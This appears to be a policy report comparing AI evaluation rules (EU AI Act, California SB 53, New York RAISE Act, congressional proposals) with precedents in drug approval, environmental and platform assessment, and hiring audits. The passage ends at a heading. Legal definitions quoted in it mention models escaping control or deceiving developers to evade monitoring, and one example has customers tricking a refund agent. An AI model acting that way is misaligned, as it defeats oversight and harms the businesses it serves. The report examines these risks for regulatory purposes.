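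The high-risk category also leaves out many systems, because it depends mostly on a system's intended purpose. An AI tutor that assesses pupils and uses the results to choose what they learn next would probably be high-risk if a school used it. A general chatbot that the same pupils use at home to do their homework probably would not be, even though it may affect their learning more.

### General-purpose models in the EU

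Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that could create "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models describes one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter concentrates on four risks: weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter's list of acceptable evaluation methods includes human uplift studies, benchmarks, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Developers can therefore use evidence about what people achieve with a model, but they may be able to comply by testing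 the model alone.

Signatories also commit to monitoring after release. They can gather feedback from users, speak to people the model affects, study public reports of misuse, or analyse usage records in a way that protects privacy. A consequential evaluation would need these methods, but the Code applies them to the narrower question of whether the systemic risks are still acceptable. A developer that found its chatbot made users slightly lonelier might reasonably conclude that this was not a systemic risk, although a slight effect on hundreds of millions of people could add up to a large harm.

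The Code's commitment on serious incidents works much like Article 73. Signatories report a death within 10 days if the model's involvement is reasonably likely, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days, then send updates and a final report. A suicide that followed months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore be reportable in the EU even though it involved only one person.

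Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

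These are the strongest powers over general-purpose models in any law described here. The Commission could use them to ask a developer for evidence about effects on users, if it could connect the request to systemic risk or another duty in the Act. But no rule makes developers collect such evidence routinely, so it may not exist when the Commission asks for it.

### California and New York

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but California and New York have passed their own. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law copies much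 of California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws cover "frontier" models, which took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The heaviest duties fall on developers of these models whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year. A company that builds a tutor or a medical chatbot on someone else's model is usually outside both laws.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. These laws require evidence before or at release, but only about catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses the tests.

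Almost everything these laws require depends on their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition is nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

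If a medical chatbot caused 1,000 dangerous delays in treatment a year, the harm would almost certainly not count, because the delays are separate incidents and bad medical advice isn't one of the three behaviours. A teenager's suicide that a chatbot contributed to would probably not count either, though it could be reportable under the EU's Code.

The definition does include a counterfactual. It excludes risks from information that people could already get, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This baseline resembles the internet-only control group in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Leaving general-purpose AI models out of the baseline is sensible, since otherwise each developer could point to its competitors' models and conclude that its own added nothing.

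But the law compares the information itself, whereas an uplift study compares what people manage to do with it. A model might find ten public papers, explain them to a novice and correct the novice's mistakes. A developer could argue that all of the information was already public, even if a trial showed that many more novices succeeded with the model. The wording doesn't make clear whether the exclusion covers this kind of help, so a regulator or court may eventually have to decide.

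#### Reports and penalties

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a long internal investigation can't delay the report. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

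Members of the public can send reports too, but the offices have to review only those from developers. The reports are exempt from public records laws. Each office will publish an annual summary without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The exemption protects trade secrets and security, but independent researchers will find it hard to calculate rates from the summaries.

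Neither law gives the state general power to stop a release because a model is dangerous. The California attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company in the top tier. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties are for failing to publish or report, making false statements, or failing to follow the company's own framework. A developer that followed a weak framework and honestly reported a bad result could comply with both laws.

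New York has gone further than California in two ways that could matter for consequential evaluation. First, it is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, and each large developer will pay a share of the office's costs, much like the pooled funding proposed for evaluators. Second, the office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask for better data on incidents, but asking about ordinary effects, such as missed diagnoses, would be harder to justify under a law that focuses on catastrophe.

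An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law dropped this requirement. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, not how their models affected people.

### Proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator for advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. California and New York lack that last power. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws.

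The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July as a single national standard, with independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since proposed a revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

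Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Requiring approval before release gives a regulator the most influence over a developer, but the regulator has to decide before millions of users have provided evidence of the model's effects. It would therefore need a way to revisit its approval as that evidence arrives.

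The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could look at usage records as well as the model, if their mandate allowed it. Liability would give developers a financial reason to find out about harm, though it could also make them reluctant to record it. It might not cover someone who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice, because that person might count as a user rather than a third party. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

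All three proposals could support consequential evaluation, but they focus on dangerous advanced models, so capability tests are the more likely starting point. Legislators could change this by adding one duty to any of the proposals. Developers whose products have more than a set number of users would have to measure a short list of serious outcomes and report them by a fixed date.

Congress has made slow progress on AI legislation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress begins in January 2027. The White House has moved faster, and its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues.

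### What is missing

M-25-21 is the closest to a consequential evaluation before deployment, because it requires agencies to state the expected benefits and compare the system with the existing process. After deployment, Canada's directive is the closest, since departments must monitor outcomes and publish information on effectiveness. The EU's high-risk rules apply to more of the private sector and have more legal force, but they mostly cover harm and compliance. A legislator could combine parts of all three into something close to a consequential evaluation with few new requirements.

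These rules would still leave three gaps. None of them requires a comparison group after release, so even a careful report of outcomes may not show what the AI system changed. They also don't require the developer and the deployer to link usage records to outcomes such as exam marks or hospital visits. People who choose a chatbot for themselves are the least protected, because no school, clinic or agency has to assess it on their behalf.

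The last gap matters most because of the number of people involved. An American benefits office that uses AI to decide claims must assess the likely effects on claimants. But if thousands of the same claimants ask a general chatbot whether they are eligible and it wrongly tells them not to apply, no rule described here clearly requires anyone to count how many people were misled.

| Rules | Evidence required | When | Who must produce it | What the authority may do |
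|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Expected effects compared with the existing process, then monitoring for harm | Before and after deployment | Federal agencies | OMB can ask for reports; agencies must stop non-compliant uses |
| US memo M-25-22 | Performance, risks and effectiveness, on data the seller can't see | Before purchase and during the contract | Federal agencies, with access from sellers | Agencies can enforce the contract |
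| Canada's directive | Forecast of impact, then outcomes and effectiveness | Before and after deployment | Federal departments | Stricter requirements at higher impact levels |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Forecast of harm to people's rights | Before first use | Public bodies and some private deployers | Receive the results; no approval step |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Performance, compliance and serious incidents | After release | Providers of high-risk systems | Require correction, withdrawal or recall |
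| EU rules on general-purpose models | Evaluations of systemic risk, monitoring and serious incidents | Before and after release | Developers of the most capable models | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall models; fine developers |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk and critical incidents | At release and after | Frontier developers | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
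| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | At release and after | Frontier developers | Seek penalties of up to $3 million; make further reporting rules |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals (not law) | Evaluations of advanced models | Before release under MONITOR; varies under the others | Developers and a new federal regulator | Block dangerous models |

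## Have similar requirements worked in other fields?

Rules that make companies assess a product's effects have worked best when the company could not sell the product until a regulator had seen the evidence. They have worked much less well once the product was on sale, or when companies could decide whether a rule applied to them. The closest precedents concern medicines, construction projects, online platforms and hiring software. For each, we can ask whether anyone did the assessment, whether it was accurate, and whether it changed a decision.

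### Medicines before approval

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The company tests the drug on animals and then on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, while Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in people with the disease. The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug. It has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, though it often accepts fewer and shorter trials through its faster routes.

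Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. They argue that these two powers reinforce each other. Companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they can't sell the drug otherwise. Companies also have a reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since much of their future profit depends on drugs it hasn't yet approved.

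The trials get done, but they don't catch every safety problem. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of 222 drugs approved by the FDA between 2001 and 2010 had a significant safety event after approval, over a median of 11.7 years. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, but only three withdrawals. Withdrawals are also fairly rare in Canada, where 22 of the 528 new substances approved between 1990 and 2009 later left the market (*How safe are new drugs?*).

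Trials before approval therefore seem to catch most of the problems that would justify keeping a drug off the market, but miss many that doctors and patients need to know about. We should expect this, because most trials are too small to reveal rare side effects.

Monitoring after approval can find some harms that trials miss. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a US database of reported vaccine side effects, which helped to reveal cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and new dosage advice for boys aged 12 to 17, the group most affected, but the vaccine stayed in use.

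However, regulators do not always reach the same conclusion about a medicine's safety. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* examines 53 medicines that had a safety warning or a withdrawal in at least one of four European countries. Only 17 had a warning or withdrawal in all four. Some of the other 36 may not have been sold in every country, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

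### Follow-up studies after approval

The FDA can also require a company to keep studying a drug after approval, for example to investigate a suspected risk. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* found that 70% of the 1,636 required studies still open in September 2024 were on schedule. That figure includes studies that were not yet due to start, and more than half of the on-schedule studies had not begun.

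The FDA required 316 studies in fiscal 2018. By September 2024, companies had completed 35% of them to its satisfaction. The FDA had released companies from another 20% because the study was no longer feasible or useful, or because the drug had been withdrawn. A further 24% were behind schedule, and most of the rest were still under way or awaiting review. An older study that Carpenter and Ezell cite similarly found that, after five years, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments for drugs approved in 2008.

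Drug studies in children often miss their deadlines. Companies often test a drug on adults first and promise to study children later. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 222 such studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies had finished 24% by the original deadline and 55% by the end of 2024. The FDA had extended the deadlines for more than half of the studies, by an average of 2.9 years. FDA statistics treat an extended deadline as the original one, so a late study can appear to be on time.

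Unfavorable results also took longer to reach doctors. When a study showed that a drug was unsafe for children or did not help them, the drug's label changed an average of 8.3 years after the drug first went on sale, compared with 5.7 years when the study led to approval for children. Companies have less reason to hurry when they expect a disappointing result, though unsuccessful studies may also be slower for other reasons, such as trouble recruiting patients. McGonigle and colleagues want the FDA to have stronger enforcement powers, since it has few ways to press a company whose drug is already on sale.

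### Selling a drug before its benefit is confirmed

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign that it probably works, but the company must then confirm the benefit. For cancer drugs, the early sign is usually that tumours shrink, while patients mostly want to know whether they will live longer or feel better. An AI system's benchmark score is similar because it is available early but might not predict the outcome people care about.

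*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had received full approval, 19% had been withdrawn, and 20% were still waiting. Each withdrawal ended approval for only one use, so the drug may still be on sale for another cancer. This makes the 19% hard to compare with the Canadian figure of 4%, which counts whole drugs.

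Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, ten were for concerns about safety or effectiveness, and nine were because the confirming evidence was never provided. The median withdrawal came 3.8 years after approval, and patients were taking the drug in the meantime.

Starting the confirming trial early seems to help. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the trial was already under way at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just 31 withdrawals and companies that start trials early may differ in other ways. But the effect is plausible, since companies can struggle to recruit patients for a trial once they can get the drug without joining one. METR had the same problem recruiting programmers who did not want to give up AI.

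Good results also tend to come first for cancer drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials which confirmed a large benefit took a median of 2.3 years, compared with 3.9 years for the others. A trial of a very effective drug can reach a clear answer sooner, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that companies delay bad news. Either way, a regulator that reviews the evidence after two or three years will tend to see a disproportionate share of good results.

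Safety information keeps accumulating after a drug is approved. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs had at least one later safety action, mostly a new warning. Two left the market for safety reasons. The FDA took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies also had to examine safety, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer study may have found more problems, or the FDA may have required closer study of drugs it already thought were risky.

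Accelerated approval has given some patients early access to very good drugs, and most of the approved uses were eventually confirmed. But Tibau and colleagues point out that some confirming trials again measured an early sign instead of survival or quality of life. An AI regulator that copied this system would have the same problem if it approved an AI tutor based on one benchmark and later accepted a second benchmark as confirmation.

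### Environmental impact assessment

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies since 1970 to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. An agency that wants to approve a highway through a wetland, for example, has to publish a draft statement, invite comments and respond to them. It also has to compare the project with alternatives, including not building it.

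Agencies usually do the assessments, because opponents can sue and a court can stop a project if the statement is missing or inadequate. But the law governs only how an agency makes its decision. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that an agency may approve a project despite its environmental harm, as long as it has properly considered that harm.

The accuracy of an environmental impact statement is easier to check when its predictions are specific. Anyone who counts the trout can check a prediction that their number will fall by at most 10% within five years, but nobody can later disprove a prediction of "minor effects on fish". An agency that worries about lawsuits has a reason to mention every possible effect, but much less reason to make a precise prediction that could turn out to be wrong. An AI impact assessment is similarly hard to check if it lists "possible over-reliance" as a risk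 without estimating how many pupils will be affected.

It is also hard to tell how often the process changes a project. Engineers may move a road away from a wetland before they publish anything, because they know they will have to describe the damage. Comparing the draft statement with the finished road would miss this benefit. The drawbacks are easier to see, particularly delay, which can affect a wind farm as much as a coal mine. Lawsuits encourage longer documents, which are easier to defend in court but take longer to write and are harder for the public to read.

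### Risk assessments for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to products that change all the time. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their "systemic risks" every year, including effects on elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

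A platform must also assess new features before launch if they are likely to have a critical impact on these risks. In 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, which they could exchange for rewards such as vouchers. The Commission was concerned that the programme could be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had not assessed this risk before launch. It opened a case and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok then suspended the programme itself and, in August 2024, made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

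The duty changed a decision here, but the Commission acted mainly because the assessment was missing, not because anyone had measured harm to users. One case also can't show that the yearly assessments usually change anything. A company can describe a risk at length, list the precautions it already takes, and conclude that they are enough.

The first assessments and audits became public in late 2024, giving outsiders official documents to examine and criticise. But the audits mainly concern whether a platform has met its legal duties. An auditor can confirm that a company assessed the risk to teenagers' mental health without finding out whether its teenage users are better or worse off. The law also gives approved researchers a right to request data from platforms, which could eventually produce better evidence than the audits.

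### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some kinds of hiring software to tell applicants about it, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and publish a summary of the audit. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law does not ban software that scores lower.

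For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit. The sample leaned towards employers that hire university graduates, so the results may differ for other kinds of work.

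These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score half the weight in each decision, and splits the rest between a CV and an interview, needs an audit. Another employer using the same tool but giving all three equal weight doesn't need one. Applicants and researchers can't see the weights, so they can't tell which employers need an audit.

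Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour.

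Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits, since a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the fine for breaking the law. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' warning that lawyers may advise clients that ignoring the law is "less risky than providing evidence for such litigation". Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may have showed little disparity, but employers with worse results may also have kept them private.

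#### What the audits measured

A larger study suggests that many of the audits were poor evidence anyway. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published by November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%.

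Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Such an audit could miss discrimination caused by how that employer uses the tool, such as setting a higher passing score.

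Missing data were a problem even when the applicants were real, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 are women, the tool selected 55 of 150 women, and the ratio is only 0.73. Using this extreme assumption for each group in turn, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Even under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, 28% could be below 0.8.

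#### The official review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

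The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. Even with better call handling, applicants could hardly complain about a tool they didn't know an employer had used. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

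*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, also concludes that the law failed to create an effective audit system. The law did produce some public information about tools that employers had kept private, and it gave auditors practice. But it provides almost no evidence about whether hiring discrimination rose or fell.

### What seems to make the difference

Much of the difference between these systems is in what happens when an organisation produces no evidence and when the evidence is bad.

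| Requirement | If the evidence is missing | If the evidence shows harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials before approval | The company can't sell the drug | The FDA can refuse approval |
| Drug studies after approval | The drug usually stays on sale, though the FDA can take action | New warnings, narrower use or withdrawal |
| US environmental assessment | A court can stop the project | The agency can still go ahead |
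| EU platform assessment | The Commission can fine the platform | The platform must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk |
| New York's hiring audits | A fine, if the city can show that the law applies | No penalty under this law, but a possible lawsuit |

A drug company can't sell a drug if it skips the trials required before approval, but it can usually keep selling one when a follow-up study is late. The FDA and the companies are the same in both cases, so expertise and good intentions probably don't explain the difference in results. New York's law is weaker still, because an employer with a biased tool may be safer publishing nothing.

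Who decides whether a rule applies matters almost as much. The FDA doesn't let companies choose whether their product is a new drug. An AI law could use a test that outsiders can check, such as the number of users, instead of one that depends on how much weight an employer privately gives a score. The EU's threshold of 45 million users is comparatively easy to check, though it would miss a harmful product with few users.

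A public register of audits would also help. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. They found employers replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. A register costs little and would show when an audit is late, but it can't improve an audit based on random numbers. To improve the audits themselves, the regulator has to set standards for the evidence and employ people who can check it.

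### Would an FDA for AI work?

Several experts and politicians have proposed an "FDA for AI". Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for regulating the most advanced general-purpose models this way may not exist yet, though they could develop. The FDA's system depends on features of medicines that these models mostly lack.

| | Medicines | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The product | A molecule with a fixed formula | A model that its developer updates and others can modify |
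| Its use | A stated condition and dose | Almost anything a user asks for |
| Who controls access | Doctors and pharmacists, for many drugs | Often nobody |
| Who makes it | Companies the regulator can identify | A few large developers, but many organisations that adapt their models |
| Known harms | Many, such as liver damage, with established tests | Some common ones, but the worst may have no precedent |

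The most important difference between drugs and AI systems is probably that a drug's formula stays fixed. Thousands of patients who take the same pill provide evidence about one product, whereas a year of conversations with a chatbot may cover several versions of it. A regulator would have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new approval. If every small update needed one, developers might delay safety fixes, but if none did, the updates could gradually turn the approved model into a different product.

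Drugs and AI systems differ in how they are used, but less than they appear to, because doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions or age groups that the FDA has not approved. A regulator could approve an AI system for a particular purpose, such as advising patients about their symptoms, much as the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease. This would suit a specialised medical chatbot but would be hard to apply to a general one, which people will ask about their symptoms whatever its approved purpose.

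Carpenter and Ezell see the lack of established indicators for catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle, since testers can only check for disasters they have imagined. They cite financial regulators, who ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Their objection is weaker for harms that trials can already measure, such as missed diagnoses or lost learning. The FDA's methods may therefore suit ordinary consequential evaluation better than the catastrophic risks for which people usually propose an FDA for AI.

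The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not approve them in advance. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Each step depended on new scientific methods as well as public crises. An AI regulator could similarly start with reports of harm and the power to remove a product, then require more evidence before release as the methods improve. Carpenter and Ezell warn that a gradual approach could be too slow for the most severe risks, because the first disaster may be irreversible. A gradual approach is easier to justify for an AI tutor, since a school that learns after a year that the tutor doesn't work can stop using it.

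## How could the results change a regulator's decision?

An evaluation is useful to a regulator only if some possible result would lead to a different decision. If a ministry would license an AI tutor whether pupils' marks rose or fell, it doesn't need to test the tutor first. A regulator should therefore work out beforehand which results would lead it to approve a system, restrict its use or take it off the market. How much evidence the regulator needs depends mainly on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could correct it later.

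### The decisions available

The table uses a chatbot that advises patients about their symptoms. The examples are invented.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Benefits outweigh harms for the people who will use the system, including groups likely to do badly | In a trial, patients choose the right care more often than with a search engine |
| Approve with limits | The same, but only for some users or uses, and evidence that the limit works | Adults only, with an age check that children rarely get past |
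| Widen in stages | Serious harm to the first group is unlikely, and someone will measure what happens to it | 1,000 patients, then 10,000 |
| Require a fix | A known fault and a plausible remedy, followed by a new test | The chatbot misses emergencies that patients describe vaguely, so the developer makes it ask more questions |
| Suspend | Credible signs of serious harm that could continue during an investigation | Doctors report several dangerous delays after an update |
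| Withdraw | Harms outweigh benefits, and no fix or limit seems likely to change that | Patients still do worse than with a search engine after two attempts at a fix |

A regulator can suspend a system on weaker evidence than it needs to withdraw one, because it can lift the suspension if the concern proves unfounded. For example, California restricted Waymo's freeway driving after only a few incidents. But a suspension that nobody reviews amounts to a withdrawal, so every suspension should have a date by which the regulator must lift it or justify a more permanent restriction.

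Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a similar list of decisions and rules for choosing between them. One rule is that when a serious harm is still possible, a limit must prevent that harm, not just reduce the number of people exposed. For example, if customers can trick an AI agent into paying refunds they aren't owed, giving the agent to only 5% of customers reduces the losses, but the trick still works. A separate program that rejects large refunds, whatever the agent decides, would block the large losses.

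This is a good rule for known faults but probably too strict for unknown ones. It would forbid a pilot to test whether a serious harm happens, unless something else already prevented that harm.

### Separating the result from the decision

Srivastava also wants regulators to keep separate records of the test result, the quality of the evidence and the decision. Suppose evaluators check 500 of the symptom chatbot's conversations and find none in which it dismissed an emergency.

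- The test result is zero failures in 500 conversations.
- The judgement of the evidence is that the true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, for this version of the chatbot and for patients like these. If the regulator had set a limit of 1% before the test, the evidence supports the claim that the chatbot meets it. If the limit was 0.1%, the question is unresolved, and evaluators would need 2,995 conversations without a failure.
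- The decision depends on other things too, such as how many people will use the chatbot, what happens to someone whose emergency it dismisses, and where they would otherwise have gone for advice.

Keeping these apart makes disagreements easier to settle. A statistician can judge whether 500 conversations are enough to support a 1% limit, but whether 1% is acceptable is a decision for an official who has to answer for it. Separate records also make it harder to mistake an unresolved question for good news. An official who reads only that evaluators "found no failures" might approve a chatbot that dismisses one emergency in 200.

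A regulator's judgement of the evidence can change even if the result doesn't. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence carry an expiry date and a list of the parts of the system it depends on. The 500 conversations would no longer support the claim if the developer replaced the underlying model, but they still would if it only changed the website's colour.

Srivastava, the independent researcher who made the proposal, says nobody has yet tested whether it improves decisions. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

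### A worked example

Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being harmful. Releasing it brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 60 if it is harmful, in whatever unit the regulator uses. The expected value of release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so a regulator with no further evidence should block it.

Now suppose evaluators can test the system first. Their test catches 80% of harmful systems and clears 90% of safe ones. The table shows what happens to 100 such systems.

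| | Safe | Harmful | Total value if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 80 | 20 | −400 |
| Systems the test clears | 72 | 4 | +480 |
| Systems the test flags | 8 | 16 | −880 |

Of the 76 systems that the test clears, four are harmful. A clear result therefore lowers the chance of harm from 20% to about 5%, and raises the expected value of release from −4 to about +6. Releasing a flagged system has an expected value of about −37, so the regulator should release only the cleared systems. Without the test it should block them all, so the test changes the decision for about three quarters of the systems.

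The test gains the regulator an average of 4.8 per system, because without it the regulator would have blocked all 100 systems and gained nothing. Testing is therefore justified only if the resources it uses and the losses from any delay total no more than 4.8 per system.

A clear result doesn't always justify release. If each harmful system caused a loss of more than 180, the losses from the four that the test missed would outweigh the benefits of the 72 safe ones. If the loss were 600, evaluators would have to catch at least 94% of harmful systems. A test that is accurate enough for an AI tutor may therefore be far too inaccurate for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

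The regulator will rarely know these numbers. It can't know that a test catches 80% of harmful systems unless it has tried the test on systems whose effects it already knows. But it may not need precise figures. With a benefit of 10 and a loss of 60, release is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below one in seven, or about 14%. Two experts who put the chance at 3% and 8% can therefore agree to release the system. If they put it at 10% and 20%, their estimates lead to different decisions, which is a good reason to collect more evidence.

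In the example, the test also blocks eight safe systems, which would have brought a benefit of 80. Regulators are unlikely to notice this mistake because they hear complaints about harmful systems that reach the market, but not about benefits that people never received. Allowing developers to appeal with new evidence would recover some of the lost benefit.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying staged permission with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for a company for a limited time, although it needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Utah Department of Commerce says the aim is to collect data on AI's "real-world impact".

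*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the pilot with Nolla Health that ends in October 2027. Adults can get creams and other topical treatments, but not pills, without seeing a doctor. The system chooses from a list of treatments approved in advance and doesn't treat severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

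Oversight loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds some protection by barring Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm and from claiming that the state endorses its product. It also lets Nolla share data with outside auditors the office has vetted, as long as individual records don't identify patients.

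#### What the reviews measure

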